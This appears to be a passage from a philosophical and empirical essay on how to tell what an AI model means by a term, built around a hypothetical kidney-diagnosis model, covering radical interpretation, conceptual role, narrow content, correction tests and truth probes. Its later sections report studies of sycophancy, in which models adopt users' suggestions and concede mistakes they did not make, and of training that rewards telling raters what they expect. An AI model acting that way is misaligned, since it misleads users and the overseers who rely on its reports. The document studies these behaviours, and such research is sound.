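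| Triangle | His beliefs are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours | Using B to interpret the model's sentence and A to report the belief it expresses |

Lewis's version of charity is more forgiving than a rule that makes Karl right as often as possible, because under it we also ascribe to him "those errors which we think we would have made" if our evidence and training had been like his. The simpler rule favours B, because B makes the model right about more patients. B has less of an advantage under Lewis's rule, because a doctor taught only by these clinicians would probably have made the same diagnosis, so the mistake that A attributes to the model is understandable.

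Davidson's interpreter could use only behaviour, and Lewis's problem requires a complete physical description of a person, which nobody has. Chalmers proposes a version of Lewis's problem for AI that starts from the computational facts, including a network's structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, and any relevant facts about its environment. Developers can know nearly all the computational facts, so this version is more practical than Lewis's imaginary one.

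Chalmers aims for a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes and wants. An entry for a chess program might record the goal of winning and a probability of 0.8 that a certain queen move will achieve it. A log for the kidney model would need an entry about the 72-year-old, but writing "she does not have chronic kidney disease" would only repeat the ambiguity.

### Meaning from conceptual role

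Conceptual role theories hold that a concept's content depends on how a thinker uses it, especially in reasoning. For example, a symbol means "and" if a thinker who accepts two claims will also accept them joined by the symbol, and a thinker who accepts the joined claim will also accept each part.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply this idea to language models. They are replying to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who imagine an octopus that learns to use "coconut" by eavesdropping on two people's messages. Because the octopus could not pick out a coconut, Bender and Koller conclude that text alone cannot teach meaning. Piantadosi and Hill respond that even people don't get the meaning of most words from the things they refer to. A postage stamp could be made of glass, or be a scent left by intelligent ants. It is a stamp because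 someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter so that the letter will be delivered. A model that has learned how stamps are connected to payment, letters and delivery has learned an important part of what "postage stamp" means.

On one view, nobody can tell from a model's training data or design what it means, because meaning depends on how the model's internal states relate to one another. The threshold of 45 in the training text is then only a clue to what the kidney model learned. If the model came to use 50 instead, its concept would have a threshold of 50.

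Piantadosi and Hill cite networks that internally arrange words in ways that resemble human similarity judgments, and a text-only model that recovered much of the structure of colour space. Millière and Buckner note that conceptual role theories traditionally require more, including sensitivity to what follows from what. A model could represent "chronic kidney disease" as close to "dialysis" and "diabetes" and still be unable to infer anything from a filtration rate of 52.

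It is also unclear which inferences help determine a word's content. Chalmers, in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, says that the inference from "bachelor" to "unmarried" helps give the word its content, while the inference from "bachelor" to "untidy" is more or less irrelevant. The inference from a year of filtration below 60 to kidney disease could be of either kind. If it is part of the concept, a model that does not draw it for older patients probably lacks the wider community's concept. If it is only a belief about the disease, the model may have that concept and be mistaken. Philosophers who follow W. V. Quine doubt that we can distinguish the two kinds of inference at all. Chalmers thinks we can, but an interpreter has to do so before she can use the model's inferences to work out what its words mean.

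Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, follow the philosopher Robert Brandom in explaining meaning by norms and inferences among language users, without using truth conditions. They propose that truth for language models is a kind of consensus, shaped partly by human feedback. This doesn't help with the kidney sentence, because the raters' consensus was 45 and the profession's is 60.

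### A test on one hundred patients

Suppose the developer gives the model the records of 100 invented patients and counts how often its verdicts match each candidate content's predictions. A and B predict the same verdict for 85 of them. The other 15 patients are over 65, with a steady filtration rate between 45 and 59 and no other sign of kidney damage, so they have the disease under A but not under B.

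| Patients | Number | Model's verdict | Matches A | Matches B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 81 | The same | Yes | Yes |
| A and B agree | 4 | The opposite | No | No |
| A and B disagree | 14 | No disease | No | Yes |
| A and B disagree | 1 | Disease | Yes | No |

A therefore matches 82 verdicts and B matches 95. We can easily construct a version of the model's own concept (D) that matches more by adding four exceptions to B's definition, each worded to fit just one patient, such as "unless he is a 58-year-old baker whose appointment was on a Tuesday". This version of D matches 99 verdicts, and a fifth exception would bring it to 100.

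To see how much these differences are worth, suppose that the model applies its concept correctly to 95% of patients and slips at random on the other 5%. Each additional match then multiplies the support for a concept by 0.95/0.05 = 19. B has 13 more matches than A, so the verdicts favour B over A by a factor of 19¹³, or about 4 × 10¹⁶. D has four more than B, so they favour D over B by

19⁴ = 130,321.

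But D is only one of many concepts that differ from B on exactly four of these patients. The number of ways to choose the four is

(100 × 99 × 98 × 97) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) = 3,921,225.

Suppose that before the test we thought B was as likely as all these rivals combined, and that each rival was equally likely. D was then 3,921,225 times less likely than B. The test favors D by a factor of 130,321, which leaves B about 30 times more likely than D. D matches more verdicts only because we chose its exceptions after seeing the verdicts.

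The result depends on the slip rate. If the model slips on only 1% of patients, each match is worth a factor of 99, and D comes out ahead by about 24 to 1. We can't work out the rate from the 100 verdicts, because we can't count slips until we know what the model means. It made five slips by B's standard and one by D's. The developer could get independent evidence by entering the four unusual records again in different words. If the verdicts change, the original ones were probably slips.

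A perfect score would in any case be suspicious, since any concept the model has must leave room for slips.

Simplicity also depends on how the patients are related. Piantadosi and Hill use an example from the psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin, in which "prime numbers or apples" seems an absurd category until we hear about Wilma, a number theorist who grew up on an apple farm. The category then makes sense as things to talk about with her. Suppose all four exceptions were very muscular patients whom the model declared healthy. Muscle raises the level of creatinine in the blood, which can make filtration look worse than it is. One short, medically sensible clause would then replace four arbitrary ones, and D would be a serious candidate even though its score would still be 99. Some philosophers go further and hold that words tend to refer to natural categories regardless of what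 the speaker knows about them, an idea called reference magnetism.

The huge factor in favour of B over A is misleading for a different reason. The calculation treats the 14 disputed verdicts as separate slips, but one false belief could explain them all. If the model has the wider community's concept and believes that the disease begins at 45 in older people, it should give exactly the verdicts that B predicts. This interpretation also scores 95, and testing more patients of the same kind won't distinguish it from B.

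The model's other beliefs are more useful here. If it has never encountered the threshold of 60, we can attribute a false belief to it as easily as Burge attributed one to his patient with arthritis. If it can state the official definition and knows that the profession uses it, attributing a false belief is much harder, because we would have to say that the model knows what the disease is, knows the woman's results, and still believes that she doesn't have it. In that case, the principle of charity favours B.

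### Quus and rabbits

Saul Kripke raised a more general problem about reading meaning from use, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply to language models. Imagine someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. We ask her for 68 plus 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

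If so, she should have answered 5. Every sum she has done so far fits both functions, so what makes it true that she meant plus?

We can do the same with the kidney model by considering a concept that agrees with B for records dated before 2030 and with A for later ones. It matches 95 of the 100 verdicts, as B does. Simplicity counts against it, as it did against the gerrymandered D, but a sceptic can ask why the model's concept should be simple. Verdicts on more patients could rule out this rival, but there will always be others.

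One reply is that meaning depends on how someone *would* answer, including in cases that have never come up. This reply suits models with fixed weights unusually well, because a developer can enter a record dated 2031 and see how the model answers. But the answers a system would give include mistakes. Barman and colleagues gave several open models, much weaker than today's best, an explicit rule for adding two numbers digit by digit. One of them, Qwen3-32B, got 90% of five-digit sums right but only 39% of 35-digit sums. It would be odd to conclude that it meant something other than addition and was right about the long sums by its own standard. Even its correct answers are little evidence of which rule it used, since it followed the given rule properly in only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums.

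To tell whether a system has made a mistake or means something different by a word, we need a standard that doesn't come from the system's own answers. On Kripke's account, that standard comes from the community, and an answer is correct if it survives people's practice of correcting one another. Barman and colleagues point out that human speakers are always subject to this practice, while a model's test answers are only compared with a fixed record of past judgments. Even an approach that starts from the individual's use of a word may therefore have to appeal to other people's use of it.

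Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. She can translate it as "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" fits just as well, because one is never present without the other. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Davidson gives a similar example in which "Rome" refers to an area 100 miles south of Rome and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities, so "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true.

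This kind of indeterminacy is harmless in the kidney case. We could take "this patient" to refer to the woman's shadow, and "has chronic kidney disease" to apply to the shadows of people with the disease, without changing whether the diagnosis is true. The choice between A and B is more serious because it does change this.

Lewis accepted that several interpretations might be equally good compromises when none satisfies every constraint. But he refused to believe that two could satisfy all of them perfectly and still differ about someone's beliefs. If anyone proved otherwise, he would conclude that he had missed a constraint. The kidney case looks like a compromise, because A does better on truthfulness if the model usually talks with members of the public, while B does better on charity if the model knows the official definition.

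### Contents that no human shares

Apart from the odd exceptions in D, the candidates have all been concepts that a doctor could have. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that AI systems may have contents that no human shares. They imagine a community where people are dying younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, traffic data and other sources, and identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be an undiscovered disease, or it might fit none of our categories. A system that writes English could likewise be using our words to express such contents.

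A system's outputs might also get their content in an alien way. Cappelen and Dever think human names refer through their history partly because of how we treat them, and that we could have treated them differently. They suggest that what "snow is white" means in the output of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, might depend on how Common Crawl, a web archive used in the model's training, extracts and stores text.

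A follower of Quine and Davidson might object that radical interpretation always produces some translation, so there can't be contents we are unable to state. Cappelen and Dever reply that we might recognise that a system is sorting things intelligently and still have no categories that sort them as it does. Radical interpretation might also be impossible to apply to AI systems, because it relies on beliefs, desires or rational action, which they may lack.

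It is harder to say why this possibility should be limited to AI systems. In another of their examples, Alex claims that a pet rock is saying that it's snowing. When Beth points out that the rock has no beliefs, intentions or conventions, Alex replies that rocks mean things in their own way, through the positions of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever agree that this reply is inadequate. An account of what gives a system's states their content has to show how that content can play its usual roles, such as explaining what the system does and how it moves from one state to another. Existing AI systems discriminate and classify things in ways we recognise, often for our purposes, and Cappelen and Dever ultimately call them "fundamentally different, but not alien".

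Piantadosi and Hill's theory gives a stronger reason to expect familiar contents from language models. They argue that text contains clues to the human concepts that produced it, just as the moon's movements contain clues to the gravity that produced them. A network can predict doctors' sentences better if it recovers the distinctions doctors make. We have no such reason to expect human categories from a system trained only on raw measurements. A language model could still discover a distinction that the people who wrote its training text never noticed, but we should initially favor B over concepts that no doctor uses.

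If the kidney model did have an alien concept, that concept should predict the model's verdicts on new patients better than B does, whereas exceptions invented to fit the first 100 patients would be useless for predicting the next 100. Doctors could use the closest human content in place of the alien concept, which Cappelen and Dever call *bridging*. B might serve for most patients, but not for those on whom it and the alien concept differ. Doctors could also try to acquire the new concept, perhaps from examples. If they merely defined "gloobish" as whatever the system detects when its red light flashes, they would have a word but understand very little of what it meant.

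### Externalism and narrow content

If externalism is right, we can't determine a model's content from its weights alone. Chalmers considers three responses. The first is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well, though we may not know in advance which ones matter, and some may be unknown. For the kidney model, these facts would include who trained it, what the guideline contains and who its users are. The second is to look only for narrow content, which Chalmers thinks may be enough for many purposes. The third is to use environmental facts where they are available and descriptions elsewhere, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

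*Inferentialism, Australian-Style* explains how one might specify a narrow content. Rudolf Carnap proposed finding out what someone means by "horse" by describing or showing her possible cases and asking which of them are horses. Once we correct for her mistakes, her answers give a rule that assigns a verdict to each possible case. Chalmers uses such rules to define narrow content. The rule for "water" picks out H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so people on both planets can share it.

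To find the kidney model's rule, we have to vary the medical world as well as the patient. Suppose we describe the 72-year-old with a filtration rate of 52 in two worlds, one where medicine's official threshold is 60 at every age and one where it is 45 for people over 65. In each case we ask whether she has chronic kidney disease, as the model uses the term.

The model might answer no both times. Its rule then doesn't depend on the official definition, and the narrow content of its original belief is roughly that she is free of the disease by the 45 standard. She is classified the same way under this content as under the training community's concept (B), so the belief is true.

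If the model answers yes in the first world and no in the second, its rule follows the official definition. The narrow content is then roughly that she doesn't have the condition medicine defines as "chronic kidney disease". The official threshold in our world is 60, so the belief is false, and the model was presumably wrong about the definition. In a world where the official threshold was 45, a second model with the same weights would have a belief with the same narrow content, and that belief would be true.

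Attributing narrow content to the model therefore does not automatically make its beliefs true. It does let the developer attribute a content without first deciding which community's concept the model has. However, Chalmers's account deliberately excludes people who have a concept only because they defer to others, and it might exclude a model that always followed the official definition for the same reason.

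The account also assumes that the words describing the cases already have content. Chalmers argues that perception can connect our most basic concepts to the world and so prevent reinterpretations like the one that moved Rome 100 miles south. A model trained only on text has no perception, so the practical solution is to give "filtration rate", "three months" and "over 65" their public meanings and work out only the content of the disputed phrase. The resulting content is close to Chalmers's third option, though not purely narrow, and a doctor could understand it.

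### Error or a different concept

The model made at least four mistakes in the 100 verdicts, whether we start from use or from the community. In four cases where A and B agree, it gave a verdict that no doctor in either group would share and that no simple concept would fit. The two approaches give different results for the 14 older patients whom the model declared free of the disease. These verdicts are errors by the profession's standard, but the model's use suggests that it is correctly applying a different concept, unless it has a false belief about the threshold.

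The kidney model's use also agrees with that of the people who trained it, so the example can't show which use determines its concept. Suppose instead that those people all used a cutoff of 45 for older patients, but the model consistently uses 50. The model then misapplies its concept to older patients with readings between 45 and 50 if that concept comes from the training community, but applies it correctly if the concept comes from its own use.

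Using a word consistently doesn't show that the model has its own concept, because errors can be consistent too. A nurse who always reads a pressure gauge five points too high doesn't have her own concept of blood pressure. The model's response to correction is better evidence. If it withdraws its diagnoses when told that clinicians diagnose these patients differently, it was making a mistake. If it maintains that the clinicians are wrong about these patients, it seems to share their concept and disagree with them about the disease. It has a different concept only if it accepts that their diagnoses are correct by their definition and its own are correct by another, as astronomers, who call oxygen a metal, accept that chemists are right to say it isn't.

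The result of this test is still a fact about the model, but it concerns how the model responds to other people. Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, calls Lewis's theory the most explicit and well-developed internalist strategy he knows, but even Lewis later gave the community more of a role. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) admitted that he had stated his problem "in an unduly individualistic way", which would have been right only if Karl were a unique being.

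For the original kidney model, the 14 verdicts are strong evidence that it does not have both the wider community's concept and a correct belief about the threshold. It could still have that concept and a false belief about the threshold. If the model also knows the official definition and distinguishes it from its own, the best interpretation is that it has the training community's concept and a true belief about the 72-year-old.

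## Testing behaviour to tell one candidate concept from another

The developer gave the kidney model the records of 100 invented patients. The wider community's concept (A) and the training community's (B) predict the same verdict on 85 of them, so the model's answers about those patients could not help tell A from B. It is more efficient for the developer to first write down each candidate concept precisely enough to give a verdict on any patient, then look for *discriminating cases*, on which two candidates predict different answers. The developer puts each of these cases to the model in several wordings and settings, then weighs the answers by how probable each candidate made them.

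The developer has to write down the candidates before testing because a version of the model's own concept (D) written afterwards can fit any set of answers, as the one with four made-up exceptions nearly did. Suppose some trial conversations suggest that the model has its own rule. Under this rule, a filtration rate below 75 counts as disease in people under 40, below 60 from 40 to 65, and below 50 in anyone older, but a low rate doesn't count in very muscular people. The developer fixes this rule as D before testing the model on any new patients. B has a threshold of 45 for people over 65 and 60 for everyone else.

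### Four patients

Anyone who has the disease under B also has it under A, so the three candidates can disagree in only four ways, and one patient can represent each. All four patients have had a steady filtration rate for more than a year and no other sign of kidney damage. "Yes" means that the patient has the disease.

| Patient | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 72, rate 52 | Yes | No | No |
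| Man of 78, rate 47 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Man of 30, rate 68 | No | No | Yes |
| Very muscular woman of 50, rate 55 | Yes | Yes | No |

The original patient, in the first row, distinguishes A from B and D, but distinguishing B from D requires another patient, such as the man of 78. A model that answers no, no, no, yes matches B on every patient.

The model might also just be reluctant to diagnose old people. To test this, the developer can enter the same record with the age changed from 64 to 66, or the rate from 46 to 44. If the verdict changes at exactly those points, general reluctance is a poor explanation.

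The muscular woman's record should say that the laboratory estimated her filtration rate from both creatinine and cystatin C, which muscle affects less. If the estimate used creatinine alone, a doctor who accepted either definition might attribute the low rate to her muscle and answer no.

These patients cannot separate B from the experts' verdict (C), which predicts the same answers unless the clinicians would make a mistake.

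### Asking in more than one way

A single answer may be a slip, so the developer needs several for each patient. The developer can ask the same question again or ask for a different use of the concept. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) compared the two with puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few coloured grids shown before and after a change. Five models from early 2026 had to use each rule in five ways: write it as a program, judge whether examples obeyed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result. They scored 63% to 89% on the ordinary version of the puzzles, which asks only for the next grid, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58% of puzzles.

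On 20 puzzles where OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had passed all five kinds of test, another round of the five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for five rounds of a single test. This small advantage almost disappears if the test that involves inventing an example is left out (15.0% against 14.4%). New examples had a clearer effect. Given ten fresh versions of the tests, GPT-5.4 failed at least one of them on 15 of the 20 puzzles.

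The developer could ask the kidney model for a diagnosis, for a program that flags patients with the disease, and for corrections to a faulty list of diagnoses. The developer could also ask it to invent a healthy-looking 72-year-old who only just has chronic kidney disease. This request doesn't indicate any threshold, so a rate of 59 in the reply would point to A, 49 to D and 44 to B.

Another variation removes the familiar words. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) replaced informative category names with labels such as "LABEL_1" to test whether models that sort political texts follow the definitions researchers give them. The models did worse, which suggests that they had been relying partly on the names. The kidney developer could define "condition K" in the guideline's terms and ask which patients have it. If the model says that the 72-year-old has condition K but not chronic kidney disease, it can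 apply a threshold of 60 and did not simply misread her results. But the developer has to remove every mention of the disease. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) ran similar tests but left some of the original names in its instructions and definitions, so it warns that its results do not isolate the effect of familiar names.

### Why a correct definition is weak evidence

Asking the model what "chronic kidney disease" means would be much quicker. This works fairly well with people, and Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. People misunderstand a concept in a small number of regular ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will give that definition and make the same mistake in every haiku, so a person who defines haiku correctly will probably write them correctly too. A model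 has *potemkin understanding* if it gives the answers that would show understanding in a person without having the concept right.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. But models that had defined a concept correctly still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for an example of it and 40% of those that asked for an edit. For judging examples, the reported failure rate is 0.55 on a scale where 1 is chance, so a little over a quarter of the judgments were wrong.

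These errors could come from a poor grasp of the right concept or a firm grasp of a different one. To tell which, the researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether the result was an example. A model with an odd but stable concept should classify its own output consistently. On the same kind of scale, the average score for self-contradiction was 0.22. GPT-4o scored 0.64, meaning it contradicted itself about a third of the time, which looks like a poor grasp.

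DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret. It contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, yet it misjudged other people's examples almost as often as the average model. A stable but different concept would produce this pattern, but the model could also have produced it by writing itself easy examples. Beger and colleagues noticed that models often produce the simplest valid example they can.

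The gap between stating a rule and using it persists in newer models. Beger and colleagues looked at puzzles where a model had written a correct program for the rule but gave a wrong answer on another test. The wrong answer matched the program's output only 21.1% of the time, and 17.1% on a set of 50 new puzzles. These figures were bound to be low, because a wrong answer cannot match the output of a program that is right in every case. The answers that did match must have come from programs that passed the checks but contained a slightly different rule. In those cases the model seems to have followed its own rule, while in the rest it broke a rule that it could state.

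The developer learns even less by asking a model to approve someone else's definition. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) removed parts of standard definitions and asked models whether the results were correct. "Standby redundancy" means keeping spare elements inactive until a primary element fails. Reasoning versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 accepted a definition that did not say what had to fail. For another term, Opus supplied the missing condition in its reasoning and still rated the incomplete definition correct. It looks more likely that Opus knew the concept and read the definition generously than that it had a different concept. The kidney model might likewise approve "a lasting loss of kidney function" whichever threshold it filled in.

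If the kidney model gives the official threshold of 60 but classifies the 72-year-old as free of the disease, it may have the training community's concept, or it may have the official one and apply it badly. Mistakes in applying a threshold of 60 should appear at every age, so if the model departs from that threshold only for people over 65 with rates between 45 and 59, this suggests that it has the community's concept.

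### Different associations

Some studies compare what models and people associate with a word, rather than what they apply it to. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated an experiment in which people had listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". The researchers asked 21 models for four properties of each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and verbal associations. The researchers then checked whether the nouns that drew, for example, many answers about emotions from people also drew many from models.

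The models mostly did not match people. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, where 1 would be a perfect match, and larger models were not reliably closer. Models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned internal states less. The estimated human ceiling was about 0.97, but that figure measures agreement between the averages of two groups of people, so a single person would also fall short of it.

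In a second task, models rated how strongly a noun relates to emotion, colour, morality and 11 other dimensions. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with human ratings, against a ceiling of about 0.87. So models can largely identify which words people connect with emotion, but do not mention emotion when they answer freely. This is good evidence that models and people have different associations with the words, but not that they have different concepts, because neither task tested what the words apply to. Two people may agree about which verdicts are just even if "justice" makes one think of courtrooms and the other of a quarrel with his brother.

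A comparison of two websites raises the same difficulty. Moltbook, launched in January 2026, is a discussion site modelled on Reddit where AI agents write the posts. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five communities that exist on both sites, using 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit. The researchers picked 15 important terms for each community, such as "grief" and "anxiety" for one where users confide their troubles. They used a small language model to turn each use of a term into a list of numbers that reflects its context, then measured the distance between the two sites' averages.

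| Community | Distance between the sites |
|---|---|
| Trading | 0.076 |
| Consciousness | 0.077 |
| Technology | 0.169 |
| Philosophy | 0.236 |
| Offmychest (personal troubles) | 0.345 |

Goyal and colleagues present this as a test of whether agents and humans mean the same things by the same words, but it measures the contexts in which the words appear. If agents write about grief in general terms and people write about their mothers' funerals, the contexts will differ even if both would agree on who is grieving. Different concepts can also appear in similar contexts. Nephrologists on both sides of the dispute mention chronic kidney disease alongside dialysis, diabetes and albumin, so this method would probably place their uses close together even though they apply the term to different patients. It is also somewhat unclear whose usage the Moltbook figures describe, since people configure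 many of the agents.

### The correction test

Discriminating patients cannot show whether the model has concept B or has the wider community's concept (A) and falsely believes that the threshold is 45 for older people. The model's response to correction might show this, as the patient's did in Burge's example. In a *correction test*, the developer tells the model that the international guideline sets the threshold at 60 for adults of every age, and checks whether it admits a mistake about the 72-year-old or says that it uses the term differently.

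Suppose the developer starts with even odds between A, combined with the false belief, and B. Under A the model will probably concede, say with probability 0.8, though it might argue that the guideline is wrong about kidneys. Under B it should explain its different definition, but it might concede anyway, perhaps because it switches to the user's meaning without mentioning it. Let that probability be 0.4. If the model concedes, then

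odds of A to B = (1/1) × (0.8/0.4) = 2 to 1.

If it doesn't concede, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.6, and the odds become three to one in favour of B.

*Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a real correction test. English and Japanese speakers apply their expressions for "knows how to" differently. When told about someone who has studied skiing in books and videos but never skied, 68% of Japanese speakers and 19% of English speakers agreed that the person knows how to ski. When told about someone who can suddenly sing well through artificial means, 17% of Japanese speakers and 79% of English speakers agreed that the person knows how to sing well. The researchers conclude that the two languages have different concepts.

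Researchers put such cases to four chatbots in 2024. Microsoft's Copilot gave the answer that most speakers of each language give about the skier and the singer, in all five attempts at each case. But when the researchers pointed out the conflict between its English and Japanese answers, it replied that it had been inconsistent. Only Google's Gemini ever gave reasons why the answers should differ between the languages. It did so three times, and the reasons were confused or missed the point.

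Copilot's answers fitted two concepts, and it conceded a mistake it had arguably not made. The questions may have encouraged this concession. In one prompt, the researchers told a chatbot that it had answered differently in other chats and asked, "What is your real answer?", which implies that one of the answers is wrong.

A model's explanation can show whether it disagrees about the facts or about the meaning of a word. Allen and Groth (2025), in *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, gave nine models 250 statements from Wikidata, a public database, together with relevant Wikipedia summaries. The models rejected statements 554 times, and GPT-4o judged that 219 of these rejections were about the meaning of a word. In one example, a model denied that chocolate is made from sugar, saying that sugar is an addition and not a primary ingredient. Nobody checked GPT-4o's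 judgments, so the total is only a rough guide. The distinction is still useful in the kidney case, where "Her kidneys are healthy for her age" is a claim about the woman and "I was using an age-adapted definition" is a claim about the word.

### When the model agrees with everyone

Language models often go along with what a user says even when they would otherwise give a different answer, a habit known as *sycophancy*. It brings the two probabilities in the correction test together. Suppose that with probability *s* the model agrees automatically, and that otherwise it responds as before. Then

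P(concede | A) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.8

P(concede | B) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.4.

| *s* | Concedes under A | Concedes under B | Odds of A to B after a concession | Chance that it does not concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 2 to 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.29 to 1 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 1.04 to 1 | 4% |

The last column is calculated from even starting odds. When *s* is 0.9, the developer learns almost nothing from a concession. A refusal would still favour B by three to one, but refusals are very rare.

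Real models differ widely in how often they adopt a suggested answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, asked models general multiple-choice questions and suggested a different answer from the one the model would give by itself. The suggestion was right half of the time. When it came from a user, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 78% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 21%. When it came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook, the figures were 98% and 27%.

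An international guideline is such a source, so a model like Sonnet 5 would probably concede whichever concept it had. A model like Opus 5 has the opposite problem, because it tends to refuse whichever concept it has. If a model ignores corrections 70% of the time regardless of its concept, a concession still doubles the odds of A, but a refusal is only slightly more likely under B (0.88) than under A (0.76).

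Two remedies for sycophancy do not help much. Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see their answers, but the user's suggestion influenced those answers about as much as before. Instructions not to be sycophantic reduced agreement with users, but also made models less likely to accept a reliable source. In a correction test, such instructions could suppress the deference that the developer is looking for.

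Comparing different sources of the same correction is more promising. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for a probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with a third party's opinion, and with the same opinion from the user. Any extra movement in the last condition is due to the user. This controls for the user's influence but not for the influence of authority, which Shapira and colleagues found to be stronger. The kidney developer could therefore attribute the threshold of 60 to the guideline in some conversations and to an anonymous wellness blog in others. A model that conceded to both sources in nine conversations out of ten would merely be complying, while one that conceded often to the guideline and rarely to the blog would look like it was deferring to medicine.

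The developer can also vary what the user suggests. In half of the conversations the user suggests that the model has made a mistake, and in the other half that it is using the term differently. With a very agreeable model (an *s* of 0.9) and 50 conversations of each kind, the model should reject the suggestion of a mistake about once under A and three times under B. It should reject the suggestion of a different usage about four times under A and twice under B. One rejection of the first kind and four of the second would favour A by nearly six to one if the conversations were independent, which is an optimistic assumption when they all come from a single set of weights. Even so, this test separates A from B much better than one in which the user always suggests a mistake.

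### What the model does after conceding

A model can accept a definition and still use the term as before. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) swapped the definitions of categories in three sets of political texts, so that the definition of a march might appear under the name "rally". Mistral-7B, a small open model, followed the new definitions only 3% to 13% of the time. It kept to the original pairing of names and definitions 21% to 56% of the time, and many of its other answers matched neither. Further training on human-labelled examples strengthened the original pairing in every comparison. Showing the model examples labelled in the new way made it follow the new definitions much more often.

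Mishra and colleagues used small models and moved whole definitions between names, whereas the kidney developer wants to know where a concept's boundary lies. Even so, their result is a good reason to ask about another patient after the model concedes that the guideline is right, such as a man of 75 with a steady rate of 50. If the model then calls him healthy, its concession is little evidence that it uses the guideline's concept.

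Suppose the kidney model gives B's answers for all four patients, however the developer asks, and correctly states in a separate conversation what the guideline says. When a user suggests that it has made a mistake about the 72-year-old, it usually replies that she has the disease by the guideline's definition but not by the age-adapted one it was using, and it keeps the two definitions apart for the next patient. It would then be hard to argue that the model has the wider community's concept and a false belief about the threshold. If it instead apologises whether the user cites the guideline or the blog, the developer learns that it is agreeable, but not whether it has a different concept or a false belief about the threshold.

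## Telling belief in a claim from belief that experts make it

We cannot use the four test patients to distinguish the experts' verdict (C) from the training community's concept (B). The same problem arises whenever experts are right about a claim *p*, because someone who asserts *p* and someone who reports what experts say about *p* will produce the same words.

Exams have this problem too. A student who thinks her professor is wrong about one disease may still write down his view to get the marks. On the questions where she agrees with him, a reader can't tell from her answers whether she is giving her own view or his.

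A capable model probably represents both how things are and what experts say about them, as people do. The question is which of these its plain statement about the patient expresses. A belief can rest on what experts say without being about experts. Most of us rely on geologists for our belief that the Earth's core is hot, but that belief is about the core.

### Why training could favour either content

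Suppose the training text contains 1,000 case notes, and in 20 of them the clinicians misapply their own definition. A network that tracked the disease would get those 20 verdicts wrong, while one that tracked what the clinicians would write could get all 1,000 right, so pretraining favors the second network. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, make the general point that a model of internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, including their superstitions.

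But the verdict in the other 980 notes depends on the patient's kidneys, so the network has to infer the kidneys' condition anyway. It could then add the clinicians' typical mistakes. If a network predicts many authors who disagree, it is even more useful to store the facts once and to store separately how each group departs from them.

Later training for correctness can favour *p*. If the developer rewards answers that agree with a biopsy or a follow-up test, a network that copies the clinicians gets less reward on the 20 mistaken notes. This effect should be strongest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

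In the kidney case, human raters do the checking. Suppose they take more time than the people who wrote the notes and catch 15 of the 20 mistakes in the notes. A network that tracks the disease then agrees with the raters on 995 patients, one that copies the notes agrees on 985, and one that predicts the raters agrees on all 1,000. Human feedback can therefore weaken the incentive to report what the note writers would say while creating an incentive to report what the raters would say.

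### How to build a truth probe

A model that believes a claim and a model that believes experts make the claim usually produce the same words, so researchers have looked for a difference inside the network. A *truth probe* is a probe trained to detect whether a statement is true. The usual method has five steps.

1. Collect statements with known truth values that the model very likely knows, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and label each one true or false.
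2. Run each statement through the model and record the activity at one layer, at the last token. Information in these networks flows only forwards, so only the last position has received the whole sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the recording is a list of 4,096 numbers.
3. Fit one weight to each number, so that a weighted sum separates the true statements from the false ones:

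   P(true) = σ(*w* · (*h* − *m*)).

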